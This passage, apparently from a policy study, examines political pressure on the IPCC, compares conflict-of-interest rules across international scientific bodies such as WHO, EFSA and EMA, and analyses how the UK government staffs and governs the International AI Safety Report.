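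Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider examined the episode in 2001 and largely agreed with Santer, though they found the rules vague about what an author could change after a plenary. Schneider was an IPCC author, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, nobody showed that the revision had misrepresented the underlying studies, and the finding stood. For its next assessment, the IPCC added review editors to check that authors deal properly with the comments they receive. The dispute affected Santer most, as he spent much of the following year defending his conduct instead of doing research.

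Governments did influence the text, both toward a clearer finding and toward a weaker one. Santer's critics were right that he had edited the chapter after a political meeting. An intergovernmental panel makes such edits likely, and the timing made an honest revision look suspicious.

### How Robert Watson lost the chair

Robert Watson, the atmospheric chemist who complained in 2025 that a few countries had hijacked the GEO-7 summary, had already faced similar political pressure at the IPCC. He chaired the panel from 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush took office, Randy Randol of ExxonMobil's Washington office faxed the White House a memo about the IPCC that included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?"

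The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, obtained the memo through a freedom of information request and released it in April 2002. That month the State Department backed another candidate, the Indian engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri, and governments elected him by 76 votes to Watson's 49.

The memo is good evidence that someone at ExxonMobil wanted Watson out, but weaker evidence that the company caused his defeat. The United States had one vote. Pachauri had wide support among developing countries, none of which had ever held the chair, and they had reasons unrelated to oil to vote for him. Watson might have lost even with American backing.

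The panel grew more confident in its findings under Pachauri, even if the memo's sender had hoped for a softer panel. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, had dismissed Pachauri in the *New York Times* as a candidate who stood for delay. In 2007 the panel judged it "very likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, up from "likely" in 2001. Later that year the panel and Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

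### Stolen emails, a wrong date and an outside review

In November 2009, weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, hackers released more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The most damaging for the IPCC was a 2004 email in which Phil Jones, the unit's director and an IPCC lead author, wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next report "somehow". The report cited both papers. A British inquiry led by the civil servant Muir Russell found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty, but criticised them for a lack of openness.

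Two months later the panel had to admit a mistake of its own. Its 2007 assessment had said that the Himalayan glaciers could very likely vanish by 2035. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, and no proper study supported it. Critics also attacked Pachauri, who had at first defended the assessment and who advised several companies while chairing the panel.

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. A committee under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, reported that August. It judged the assessment process a success overall, but found that reviewers' doubts about the glacier passage had not been dealt with adequately. It also passed on a complaint from scientists in developing countries that some focal points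 nominated the wrong people, either because they did not know the right ones or because "political considerations are given more weight than scientific qualifications".

The committee recommended limiting the chair to one term, publishing the criteria for choosing authors, and creating an executive committee that included outsiders. Governments agreed to limit future chairs to one term and set up an executive committee, but filled it from the panel's own leadership. They also adopted a procedure for correcting errors and the panel's first conflict-of-interest policy. The hostile attention led to useful reforms and did not change any major conclusion. The panel had to withdraw the glacier date because it was wrong, regardless of who noticed the error.

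### The American withdrawal

In February 2025 the US government targeted participation in the IPCC rather than the panel's findings. NASA cancelled a support contract and kept its chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, at home. Reuters (2025) reported a stop-work order for staff of the US Global Change Research Program and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) who dealt with one of the IPCC's working groups. The United States then missed that month's plenary in Hangzhou, China, the first it had skipped since 1988, and the next one in Lima. The State Department, which had always nominated American authors and helped them travel, no longer did either.

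Ten American universities and colleges had prepared another way to nominate researchers, using the right they already held as registered IPCC observers. In March 2025 they formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, hosts it. AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) invited researchers to apply through an online portal, and by April the alliance had nominated more than 280 people.

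The workaround largely succeeded. Tandon counted 55 authors at American institutions, second only to Britain's 59 but down from 74 at the same stage of the previous assessment. Because the total number of authors also fell, the American share dropped only from about 10 percent to 8, and some of that drop may reflect the bureau's effort to recruit from the global south. The number of government scientists fell much more steeply. NOAA had eight authors in the previous assessment and now has one, who retired from the agency in April 2025.

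On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. In practice this changed little. The panel is not a treaty, so there is no formal way to leave it. The IPCC responded the next day that any UN member could take part, "with or without a formal announcement". American nominations continued through the universities. According to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, more than 70 American or US-based experts are serving, including review editors and committee members. NASA abolished Calvin's post, but she remained co-chair of a working group and answered governments' questions at the plenary in Bangkok in March 2026.

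The alliance cannot take the government's place in negotiating the summaries, because only governments do that. Pamela McElwee, the Rutgers University professor who chairs the alliance, stressed in Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute's *President Trump Pulls U.S. Out of Global Climate Treaty* that the missing delegation matters most in those negotiations. But its absence also means that an administration that rejects climate science has given up its chance to weaken the wording of the next assessment. Philanthropies and the alliance have replaced the government as the authors' sponsors and now help pay for their travel.

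### The fight over the timetable

The governments still on the panel have delayed its next assessment more than the government that left. In January 2024 they agreed to produce three main reports, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, but they could not agree on a schedule. The date matters because countries will complete the second "global stocktake", a review of their collective progress under the Paris Agreement, at a summit in late 2028, and a report published in 2029 will be too late for it.

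Many developed countries, the small island states and the group of least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). They say a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour and allow wider participation.

Governments had failed to agree on the schedule at five meetings in a row before they met in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Bomzan (2026) describes the arguments there in detail in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. She writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group whose coverage is sympathetic to the slower schedule. India said it was concerned about whether scientists from developing countries could participate meaningfully, and Kenya also raised representation. Saudi Arabia cited overlapping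 reviews and the limited capacity of many governments, and rejected a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group". Russia thought there was minimal risk that a longer schedule would lose authors or leave the literature out of date.

The delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables. All four would publish the climate science report in April or May 2028. Two would also publish the other two reports by that October. A third would delay the report on cutting emissions until February 2029, and the fourth, which drew on Saudi and Indian submissions, would delay both remaining reports until 2029. Under all four, only the climate science report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Two years earlier, governments had been discussing whether all three reports could meet that date. So opponents of the faster schedule had gained something from the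 delay before governments had decided anything.

The meeting ran past its scheduled end on 16 October. Many delegates from the poorest countries and small islands had to leave, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*).

A former IPCC author, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, called resistance to a deadline a "clear tactic" for playing down climate science. That is plausible for Saudi Arabia, given its oil exports and its record on the GEO-7 summary. But the argument about capacity has some basis. Before the talks resumed online in December, more than 30 African governments warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting that fewer than ten African countries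 had managed to take part. Still, the opponents do not speak for all the countries whose difficulties they cite, since the least developed countries have the smallest scientific ministries and, as a group, want the faster schedule.

Early on 4 December, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, which averted a shutdown of much of the panel's work, and postponed talks on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC welcomed the result in a press release. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

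Skea had said in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026, which they can no longer do. The panel decides by consensus, so a failure to agree favours states that want delay. Unless Skea's estimate was too cautious, the states that wanted a later date have got one without a vote and without persuading the other side.

### What the pressure changed

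Three decades of pressure have not visibly weakened the panel's central conclusion that people are warming the planet. The panel called human influence on the climate "discernible" in 1995 and "unequivocal" in 2021. Between those reports, it changed chairs, faced hostile lawmakers and had its American funding cut twice. That record would be hard to explain if governments or oil companies controlled the findings.

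There is some evidence that political pressure has had a minor influence on the panel's reports. In 2014 governments cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, though the full report kept them. Pressure may also act less visibly, by making scientists who expect an attack write more cautiously. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared past projections with later observations and found that climate scientists, including the IPCC's authors, had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They attributed this mainly to scientists' habit of restraint. Political pressure could produce the same pattern, and their comparison cannot distinguish between the two causes.

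Governments also try to influence what authors read. At the Bangkok meeting in March 2026, Saudi Arabia, with India's support, demanded that a working group delete an annex to its progress report. The annex described a workshop on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly or irreversibly. Saudi Arabia objected that the workshop had passed recommendations to authors without the panel's approval. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records that Xiaoye Zhang, the working group's Chinese co-chair, defended the workshop, and that Skea refused to delete the annex. The demand failed, but authors probably noticed that work on tipping points is likely to cause them trouble.

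The same meeting showed how much the public record depends on outside reporters. Germany and France objected that the panel's official minutes do not identify who said what. Saudi Arabia rejected a French request to include everything delegates said, and suggested identifying speakers only as from a developed or developing country. Governments could not agree and deferred the minutes of three meetings. Without outside reporters, it would be much harder to tell who had asked to remove the annex.

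Pressure has had clearer effects on people, timing and participation. Watson was replaced as chair, Santer lost a year of work, and American agencies withdrew nearly all their scientists. The next assessment will probably arrive too late for the decisions it was meant to inform. A government that cannot win an argument about the evidence can try to delay the report instead, because even a scientifically flawless report can fail its readers if it is late.

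Supporters of the intergovernmental model can point out that the panel has survived these pressures. An interviewee on Living on Earth's *US Leaves Top Climate Science Body* (2026) doubted that it would have survived an American exit in 1995 or 2001, when it depended on a few countries, but thought it could survive one now because so many governments rely on it. Bolin's argument has held up well on this point. Countries have kept funding and defending an institution they consider partly theirs, whereas a body of independent experts might have shut down when its largest backer left.

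Critics reply that the same membership lets opponents obstruct the panel's work from within. Saudi Arabia can block a calendar by withholding consent, so it does not need to attack a lead author in a newspaper. Some governments want to extend this power, and in Bangkok they proposed using a review of the panel's procedures to require consensus on more decisions.

Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different powers. Governments' support made the panel durable, and they gave it largely because they had commissioned the assessments and accepted the results. It is much less clear that the panel benefits from letting a single government hold up the date of a report whose outline all of them have approved. India and Kenya would answer that, without this power, a majority could set a pace that shuts out their scientists. That worry is fair, but help with staff and travel would address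 it better than a veto.

The General Assembly removed this means of pressure when it required the UN Panel to produce a summary report every year. But the panel's members serve three-year terms, so in 2029 governments will be able to replace an outspoken expert, as they replaced Watson, without changing any report.

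## How conflict-of-interest rules developed, 2000 to 2026

A company that wants to influence a scientific panel is likely to work through the panel's members. Since 2000, most international assessment bodies have adopted or tightened rules to prevent this. Under these rules, experts declare their interests and someone decides whether they can take part. The rules cover money from companies in detail but do much less to protect against pressure from governments.

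WHO, its cancer agency IARC, the IPCC and the biodiversity panel IPBES leave most conflict-of-interest decisions to the judgement of staff or colleagues, while two EU agencies, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), settle most cases with fixed limits.

### Rules that depend on judgement

WHO requires a declaration from everyone who advises it in a personal capacity, including peer reviewers and unpaid volunteers. Company spokespeople and government delegates can attend without one because they are not seen as independent experts. On WHO's standard form, experts list jobs, consulting and research support from the past four years for themselves, their spouse and their children. They need to list shares only if these are worth more than $5,000 in total, and free equipment or travel only if it is worth more than $1,000. If an expert leaves out an amount,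 WHO assumes that it is significant. Every expert must also disclose money from the tobacco industry, whatever the subject of the meeting.

The WHO unit that runs the meeting reviews the forms and can consult the organisation's ethics office. Staff weigh the interest's possible influence on the expert against the available safeguards, and consider whether someone else could do the job. They can announce the interest and let the expert take part, exclude the expert from part of the work, or exclude them altogether. The chair and most of the members should have no conflicts.

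*WHO Conflict of Interest Guidelines*, a web page by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, reproduced an early version of the guidelines that was apparently missing from WHO's public website. WHO has since begun to publish candidates' names and short biographies before a panel first meets, and it gives the public at least two weeks to report interests that the candidates left out.

IARC uses WHO's form but can also admit an expert with a conflict as an "invited specialist", as it did with Christopher Portier.

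The task group that drafted the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 looked at the rules international organisations apply to their salaried staff, but considered them inappropriate for volunteer scientists and a potential barrier to participation (IPCC, 2011). The policy, last amended in IPCC (2024), covers the panel's leaders, lead authors, review editors and professional support staff. They must declare current interests that are "significant and relevant", but the policy gives no monetary threshold for what qualifies.

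The leaders of each IPCC working group review their authors' conflict-of-interest forms. A committee of the panel's senior elected officials and two outside lawyers reviews the leaders' forms and decides the hard cases. An author with a conflict must resolve it, for example by selling shares or staying out of certain discussions, or leave. The committee can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception.

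IPBES, which assesses the state of biodiversity for governments, adopted much of the text of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy. IPBES's *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures* has no exception for irreplaceable authors. Its conflict-of-interest committee includes a member from each of the five UN regions, so the panel's leaders are a minority on it.

### Fixed limits

EFSA assesses food risks for the EU. Under the rules in EFSA (2025), nobody who works for an affected company or owns any of its shares can join a scientific panel, though funds that the expert does not control are exempt. Consulting or advisory work on the panel's subject disqualifies an expert for two years after it ends. Private research funding also disqualifies an expert if it made up more than 25 percent of their relevant research budget over the previous two years. EFSA's staff look up each interest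 in a table that gives a yes or a no, and its legal unit checks the answer. The director can grant a waiver for a working group that cannot find anyone else, but never to a person with a current industry job or shares.

EFSA also stops experts from reviewing their own work. If a study is one of many on the agenda, its author steps out while the others discuss it. If the study is the main subject, its author cannot join the group. The IPCC policy has no equivalent rule, so climate scientists can assess literature that includes their own papers.

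The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines, rewrote its rules after EU courts found gaps in them. The patients' federation EFA explains that the gaps mainly concerned researchers who worked with one company and might then evaluate a competing product. *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since May 2025, bars anyone who works for a drug company or owns shares in one. An expert who has consulted for a company cannot take part in decisions on its medicines for three years afterwards. If the advice concerned only one medicine, the restriction applies only to that medicine. Company grants to an expert's institution lead to restrictions for chairs and for rapporteurs, the members who lead an assessment, but not for ordinary members.

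The newest international panel, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, still has no conflict-of-interest policy in force, as far as the public record shows. Governments founded it in June 2025 and sent a draft policy to its first plenary, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025). The plenary met in February 2026, spent the week arguing over rules of procedure, and ended without fully completing any of its expected deliverables (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Late in the year, delegates were still preparing for the second part of that session, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026), and the rules of procedure were still a draft.

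| Body | Who declares | What counts | Who decides | Is it public? | If there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Members, advisers, peer reviewers | Past four years; shares above $5,000 | WHO staff | Summary only | Disclosure, partial exclusion or total exclusion |
| IARC | Participants in evaluations | As for WHO | IARC staff | Summary, before the meeting | Attendance without a part in the evaluation, or exclusion |
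| IPCC | Leaders, lead authors, review editors, support staff | Current interests; no amounts | Working group leaders or a committee | No | Resolve it or leave; rare published exceptions |
| IPBES | As for the IPCC, plus expert groups | Current interests; no amounts | Committee with regional members | No | Resolve it or leave |
| EFSA | Panel and working group members, peer reviewers | Any current shares; two years after consulting; private research money above 25 percent | Staff and legal unit | Yes | Exclusion or recusal; rare waivers |
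| EMA | Committee members and experts | Any current shares; three years after consulting | EMA staff | Yes | Exclusion, or limits by company or medicine |
| Chemicals panel | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Draft policy only |

### One expert under different rules

Suppose a toxicologist owns $4,000 of shares in a company whose product is under assessment. She finished a $6,000 consulting job for the company 25 months ago. The company funds 30 percent of her laboratory's research on the subject, and public money funds the rest. The type of product depends on the agency she applies to, such as a food additive for EFSA or a medicine for EMA.

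Her shares are below WHO's $5,000 threshold, so she need not list them as an investment, though she might mention them under a general question about anything that could affect her objectivity. The fee falls within the four-year window, and WHO treats more than $5,000 from one company in a year as significant. She must also declare the laboratory's funding, but WHO sets no percentage limit for it, so the outcome depends on the staff's judgment. Since the company's product is under assessment, they would probably keep her out of that decision and might exclude her entirely. With the same information, IARC could still invite her as a specialist.

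The IPCC would probably ignore the author's fee because the job is over. She would have to decide for herself whether $4,000 of shares is "significant". Her working group's leaders could ask her to sell the shares and stay out of passages on the company's technology. She could then remain an author, but readers would not learn of the arrangement. IPBES would have the same options.

EFSA would reject her for the shares alone. If she sold them, she would immediately clear that objection, because EFSA has no waiting period for past investments. The consulting job would not count against her either, although it would have barred her two months earlier. But her laboratory's private funding would still disqualify her. In an EFSA example with almost the same figures, €60,000 of private money in a relevant budget of €200,000 is a conflict, and €40,000 is not.

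EMA would also reject her until she sold her shares, but it would treat her other two interests in the opposite way. The fee falls within its three-year window, so she could not work on the company's medicines, or at least not on the one she had advised about. The laboratory grant would not restrict her as an ordinary member, as long as the company paid her institution and she was not helping to develop the medicine under an agreement with the company.

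So two agencies of the same union would keep the same person out for different reasons. Neither agency's policy gives evidence that two or three years is the right wait, and the numbers look like the result of bargaining. In 2017 the European Parliament and campaigners wanted EFSA to wait five years and to count research funding. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that EFSA's executives rejected both demands, and that they opposed the longer wait because EFSA would lose more expertise. EFSA kept the two-year wait but eventually counted research funding when it exceeded the 25 percent limit. *We want to get rid of conflict of interests*, from the Parliament's Green group (Greens/EFA), called that limit "questionable" and objected that EFSA disregarded public-private partnerships.

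Any fixed threshold will produce some unreasonable results in cases close to it. But the toxicologist could work out EFSA's decision before applying, and a journalist could check it afterwards. Neither could do so under WHO's balancing test or the IPCC's "significant and relevant" standard.

### Evidence on whether the rules work

IPCC (2016) records that in 2013 the IPCC's committee checked the forms of all 45 members of the panel's two elected bureaus and found no conflict of interest. There may have been none, but the result is hard to interpret because some committee members worried that the forms contained too little information to judge, and senior officials of the panel were reviewing their own colleagues.

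Outside auditors have been harsher on bodies with stricter rules. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined four EU agencies, including EFSA and EMA, and found that none managed conflicts of interest adequately, though it rated EFSA's and EMA's policies the most advanced. EFSA now checks a random sample of declarations twice a year and can demand an expert's tax return. If an expert hid a conflict, EFSA can dismiss them, ban them for up to ten years, and re-examine the reports they worked on. A tax return might well have exposed the tobacco industry's payments to Gaston Vettorazzi. WHO's guidelines rely on internet searches, earlier declarations and tips from the public.

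Some experts leave out conflicts of interest when they think nobody will check. Cole Wayant and colleagues (2018) compared the disclosures of 344 American cancer doctors who had written up drug trials with a federal database of company payments. About a third had not fully disclosed payments from the trial's sponsor. These disclosures were for journal articles, but panels ask for much the same information and usually have no such database to check it against.

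In 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ* that scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' makers. The scientists had disclosed these ties elsewhere, but WHO had not mentioned them in the guidance. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions in the 2009 pandemic.

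Disputes over the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) have been more about what counts as a conflict of interest than about undisclosed ties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment errors* (2017) found financial conflicts among 46 percent of the agency's panel members. The group worked largely from declarations that EFSA had published, and it counted ties that EFSA considered acceptable. The figure therefore shows how much the result depends on the definition of a conflict, and provides little evidence about whether experts were honest.

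The best evidence on whether a declared interest changes what an expert decides comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, whose advisers vote in public. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of its drug committees. At 73 percent of them, at least one adviser had disclosed a conflict, yet only 1 percent of advisers stepped aside. Removing the votes of advisers with conflicts would have made the margins less favourable to the drugs but would not have reversed any result. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15 years of votes by nearly 1,400 advisers. Those with ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote for it, while those with ties to several competing companies did not. If that holds elsewhere, a rule that merely counts ties will exclude some harmless people, and the greater concern is experts like the toxicologist, whose three ties are all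 to one company.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, apparently because they expected the guessers to discount their advice or felt that the warning excused them. The guessers did discount the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those made without the disclosure.

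Panel members have knowledgeable colleagues who can challenge them, so the effect is probably weaker on panels than among strangers in the jar experiment. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein also found, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), that the prospect of disclosure led many advisers to avoid conflicts when they had the choice. Disclosure seems to be better at deterring conflicts than at warning people about them. WHO acknowledges in its guidelines that publishing an interest "does not eliminate the conflict" and only helps others judge the expert's views more critically.

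Strict enforcement can also delay decisions. In March 2024, the EMA discarded its neurology advisers' opinion on lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, within eleven days of their meeting. It did so because of a new court ruling on conflicts of interest, for reasons unrelated to the drug, according to Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). The manufacturer and patients had to wait longer for a decision.

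### Public registers or confidential forms

EFSA and EMA publish their experts' declarations online. WHO keeps the forms confidential but summarises relevant interests in its reports. The IPCC and IPBES publish nothing from their forms unless they have to explain an exception or an expert consents, and they destroy them after five years.

The main argument for a public register is that people outside the secretariat can check it. Former colleagues, rivals and reporters know things that the secretariat does not, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not have made its count from confidential forms. Destroying the forms also makes it harder to investigate a case like Vettorazzi's years later.

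Defenders of confidentiality worry about privacy, recruitment and harassment. The privacy concern is fair, especially for relatives, who did not apply to join a panel. But a register can give a range of amounts, as WHO's summaries do, without listing a spouse's investments. The recruitment argument is harder to assess. EFSA and EMA still fill their panels, which suggests that public registers do not deter everyone. But a national drug regulator may release staff for EMA's work more readily than a university releases a professor for years of unpaid writing at the IPCC.

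Harassment is a real danger for panel members, as Monsanto's legal demands to IARC's glyphosate panel showed. Keeping disclosure forms confidential would have protected those scientists very little, because Monsanto needed only their names to send the letters, and almost every panel publishes names. A public register of interests does give hostile critics more material, since they can turn any declared tie into an accusation, but experts whose ties come out later are usually in a worse position.

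### Conflict and bias

The IPCC considers it a conflict of interest when someone could secure "a direct and material gain" from a report. It addresses bias by appointing people with other views to the same team, and IPBES takes nearly the same approach. The reasoning is that most experts have opinions about their subject, so excluding people with opinions would leave a panel with very little expertise.

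In practice, the line between bias and interest is blurry. The IPCC also tells authors to disclose seats on the boards of advocacy groups, which often bring no material gain. WHO accepts that experts have "intellectual bias" but may treat it as an interest to manage when an expert leads an organisation that has repeatedly taken a fixed position on the question. Such an expert can be expected to defend that position. On a 2020 form, WHO explicitly asks its vaccine advisers about interests of an "intellectual nature" (WHO, 2020).

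EFSA goes further by applying its ban on industry employment to campaign groups and other lobbying organisations. The ban would probably have excluded Portier if his campaign group had lobbied on EFSA's work. The IPCC might have kept him as an author and balanced him with someone from industry.

WHO and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, disagree about whether to seek experts with strong views. WHO tells its staff to prefer experts with open minds to those known for strong views. IAP argues in its policy that a panel may need one strongly held view to balance another, and that rigid standards are therefore unworkable. It makes the same point about experts who hold several positions. Balancing strong views is the better approach where a field is split and both camps have evidence. It works badly if the organisers misjudge where the middle of the field lies,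 which they can't learn from declaration forms.

### Experts who work for governments

Almost none of these rules treats a government salary as a conflict in itself. EFSA exempts teaching, research and other public-interest work for public institutions. Its one exception is for people whose public job is to manage the risk that the panel assesses, such as an official who decides whether to authorise a pesticide. They are ineligible while they hold the job and for two years afterwards. The IPCC and IPBES tell authors to avoid approving text on a government's behalf if they helped to write it. WHO's experts promise to give their own views rather than those of their employer or government.

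These limits are sensible, and a wider ban would be unworkable because a large share of the world's climate and health scientists work for public bodies. But the limits cover only formal roles. An expert at a ministry could comply with all of them and still know which finding the minister would prefer, and a form covering shares and fees will not reveal that.

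## A report commissioned and staffed by a national government, 2023 to 2026

The British government employs most of the people who organise the Safety Report. These staff do not write the text, but they help to recruit the writers, collect comments on the drafts and keep the schedule. The government has its own interests in AI, though most other panels would not count a government salary as a conflict of interest.

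### The commission

The governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, and the UK, as host, chose its chair. According to a government notice, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024), the UK "commissioned" Yoshua Bengio, who also sat on a UN scientific advisory board. By contrast, governments elect the IPCC's chair, and the members of the UN Panel elected their own co-chairs. The Safety Report's published procedures do not cover how a chair takes or leaves office.

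The secretariat went to the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government had founded the institute that same month to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), credits a "UK Government Secretariat" and one person from Mila. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists eight people from the institute and two from Mila. By 2026 the list had nine people from the institute and five from Mila. Three of the institute's original eight and both of Mila's original two were still on it.

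Mila's contribution gives the chair some staff who do not answer to a British minister. But they work at his own institute, so they are better placed to help him resist the British government than to challenge him.

### Who decides what

Bengio wrote in the forewords to both of these editions that the British government's agreement to "complete independence" for the writers had been important to him. The government published the procedures on 1 February 2024, as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They do not explicitly promise complete independence, but they give the chair the final decision on nearly everything. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* lists their publication among the institute's own achievements, although Bengio and the Expert Advisory Panel also agreed to the procedures.

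The chair chooses the writers and appoints the senior advisers, established researchers who guide the writing. He has final authority over the report's scope and content, "including wording in the final version". The secretariat advises him on whom to pick and handles recruitment.

Bengio chairs at least two meetings of the advisory panel during each report, and the panel later receives a near-final version. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts, then the panel and the other reviewers commented on a combined draft. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. This work is clerical, but summarising 30 sets of comments for a busy chair gives the secretariat some influence over which ones he notices.

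When panel members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat first look for a consensus. If they cannot find one, the chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee therefore cannot block the Safety Report's text, whereas a government can block an IPCC summary over one sentence. The interim edition has a section near the end called "Differing views". Neither full edition lists such a section in its contents, though objections could still appear in footnotes.

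The British state owns the text. All three editions carry a Crown copyright or ownership notice, and the first two also have a number in DSIT's research series. Ownership gives the government little control over a published edition, because it releases each one under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. Ownership could matter more before publication, if the government and the chair disagreed about whether to release a draft. The procedures cover disputes within the advisory panel, but not between the chair and the government.

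Under the procedures, reports should be transparent about contributors' interests, but there is no declaration form, threshold or committee of the kind that WHO or the IPCC uses. The process should also be public, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". This exception limits what outsiders can learn but does not give anyone power over the wording.

The procedures also covered only the interim and first full editions, and were due for review before any further report. The government's page for them shows only one update since February 2024, to the list of panel members. The 2026 edition therefore came out without publicly revised procedures, although its own short account describes much the same process.

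### The people governments send

Britain determined which countries could advise on the report when it chose whom to invite to the Bletchley summit. The 30 countries it invited each name one member of the advisory panel, as do the EU, the UN and, since the first full edition, the OECD. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries among the 30. Each government can nominate anyone it likes, since the procedures set no qualifications and the chair, who chooses the report's writers, has no right to reject a nominee.

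The fullest public list with job titles is *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, which the British government updated in July 2025. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone by then. The United States still had a member, though it later declined to back the 2026 edition. The 28 nominees, including the American, worked in the following places.

| Main workplace | Number | Countries |
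|---|---|---|
| Ministry, government office or state agency | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| State research or advisory body | 2 | China, Netherlands |
| University | 4 | Brazil, Chile, India, South Korea |
| Company | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| Other research centre or expert committee | 5 | Germany, Indonesia, Rwanda, Spain, Ukraine |

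At least 17 of the 28 therefore worked for the state. The count depends on judgement, because several of the universities are public and job titles do not settle whether the Rwandan and Ukrainian bodies, which have links to government, count as part of the state. The list also gives the South Korean nominee the same title as the Nigerian one, apparently by mistake, since the January 2025 edition places him at Seoul National University. The three international organisations sent their own officials.

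People who work for a government can still judge evidence well, and some governments nominated scientists. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, and China nominated a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Other governments evidently were not looking for a scientist. Türkiye sent the head of its industry ministry's department for European and foreign relations, and the United States sent a government lawyer. Britain, the host, had both the staff who processed the advice and a seat among the advisers, held by the chief scientific adviser at DSIT, the ministry that housed the secretariat.

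A country's nominee to the panel need not work for its government, as Australia's seat shows. The interim edition listed Bronwyn Fox under CSIRO, the national science agency. By January 2025 she was at the University of New South Wales but still on the panel. The seat was empty that July. For the 2026 edition Australia sent Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, which is part of CSIRO. The Australian industry department calls Fox "Australia's representative" on its web page about *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), and uses the same phrase for Zhu on its page about the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues.

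Both are researchers, and neither came from a ministry that sets AI policy, but it is unclear whether they were meant to give Australia's view of the drafts or their own. The General Assembly required the UN Panel's members to serve in a personal capacity. The Safety Report's procedures have no such requirement and call its panel members "nominated representatives". A scientist at CSIRO may well comment as freely as a professor would, but only as long as the government that chose him allows it.

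### What "technical feedback only" allows

The advisory panel's role has shrunk, at least on paper. According to the credits of an October 2025 update on AI capabilities, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the panel "provided technical feedback only", and the 2026 edition repeats the phrase. The credits of the two earlier editions contain no such limit, and in the interim edition Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" as well as for its comments on the draft.

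Neither publication defines the phrase where it appears. On an ordinary reading, a nominee can point out a wrong claim, a missed study or an overconfident forecast, but cannot approve or block the text. According to the credits, neither the report nor its panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach.

This protects governments as much as it protects the writers. A government can let its expert review a chapter on loss of control of AI systems and still oppose every proposal to regulate them without contradicting itself. Without that assurance, some governments might not take part in the panel, which includes both China and Saudi Arabia.

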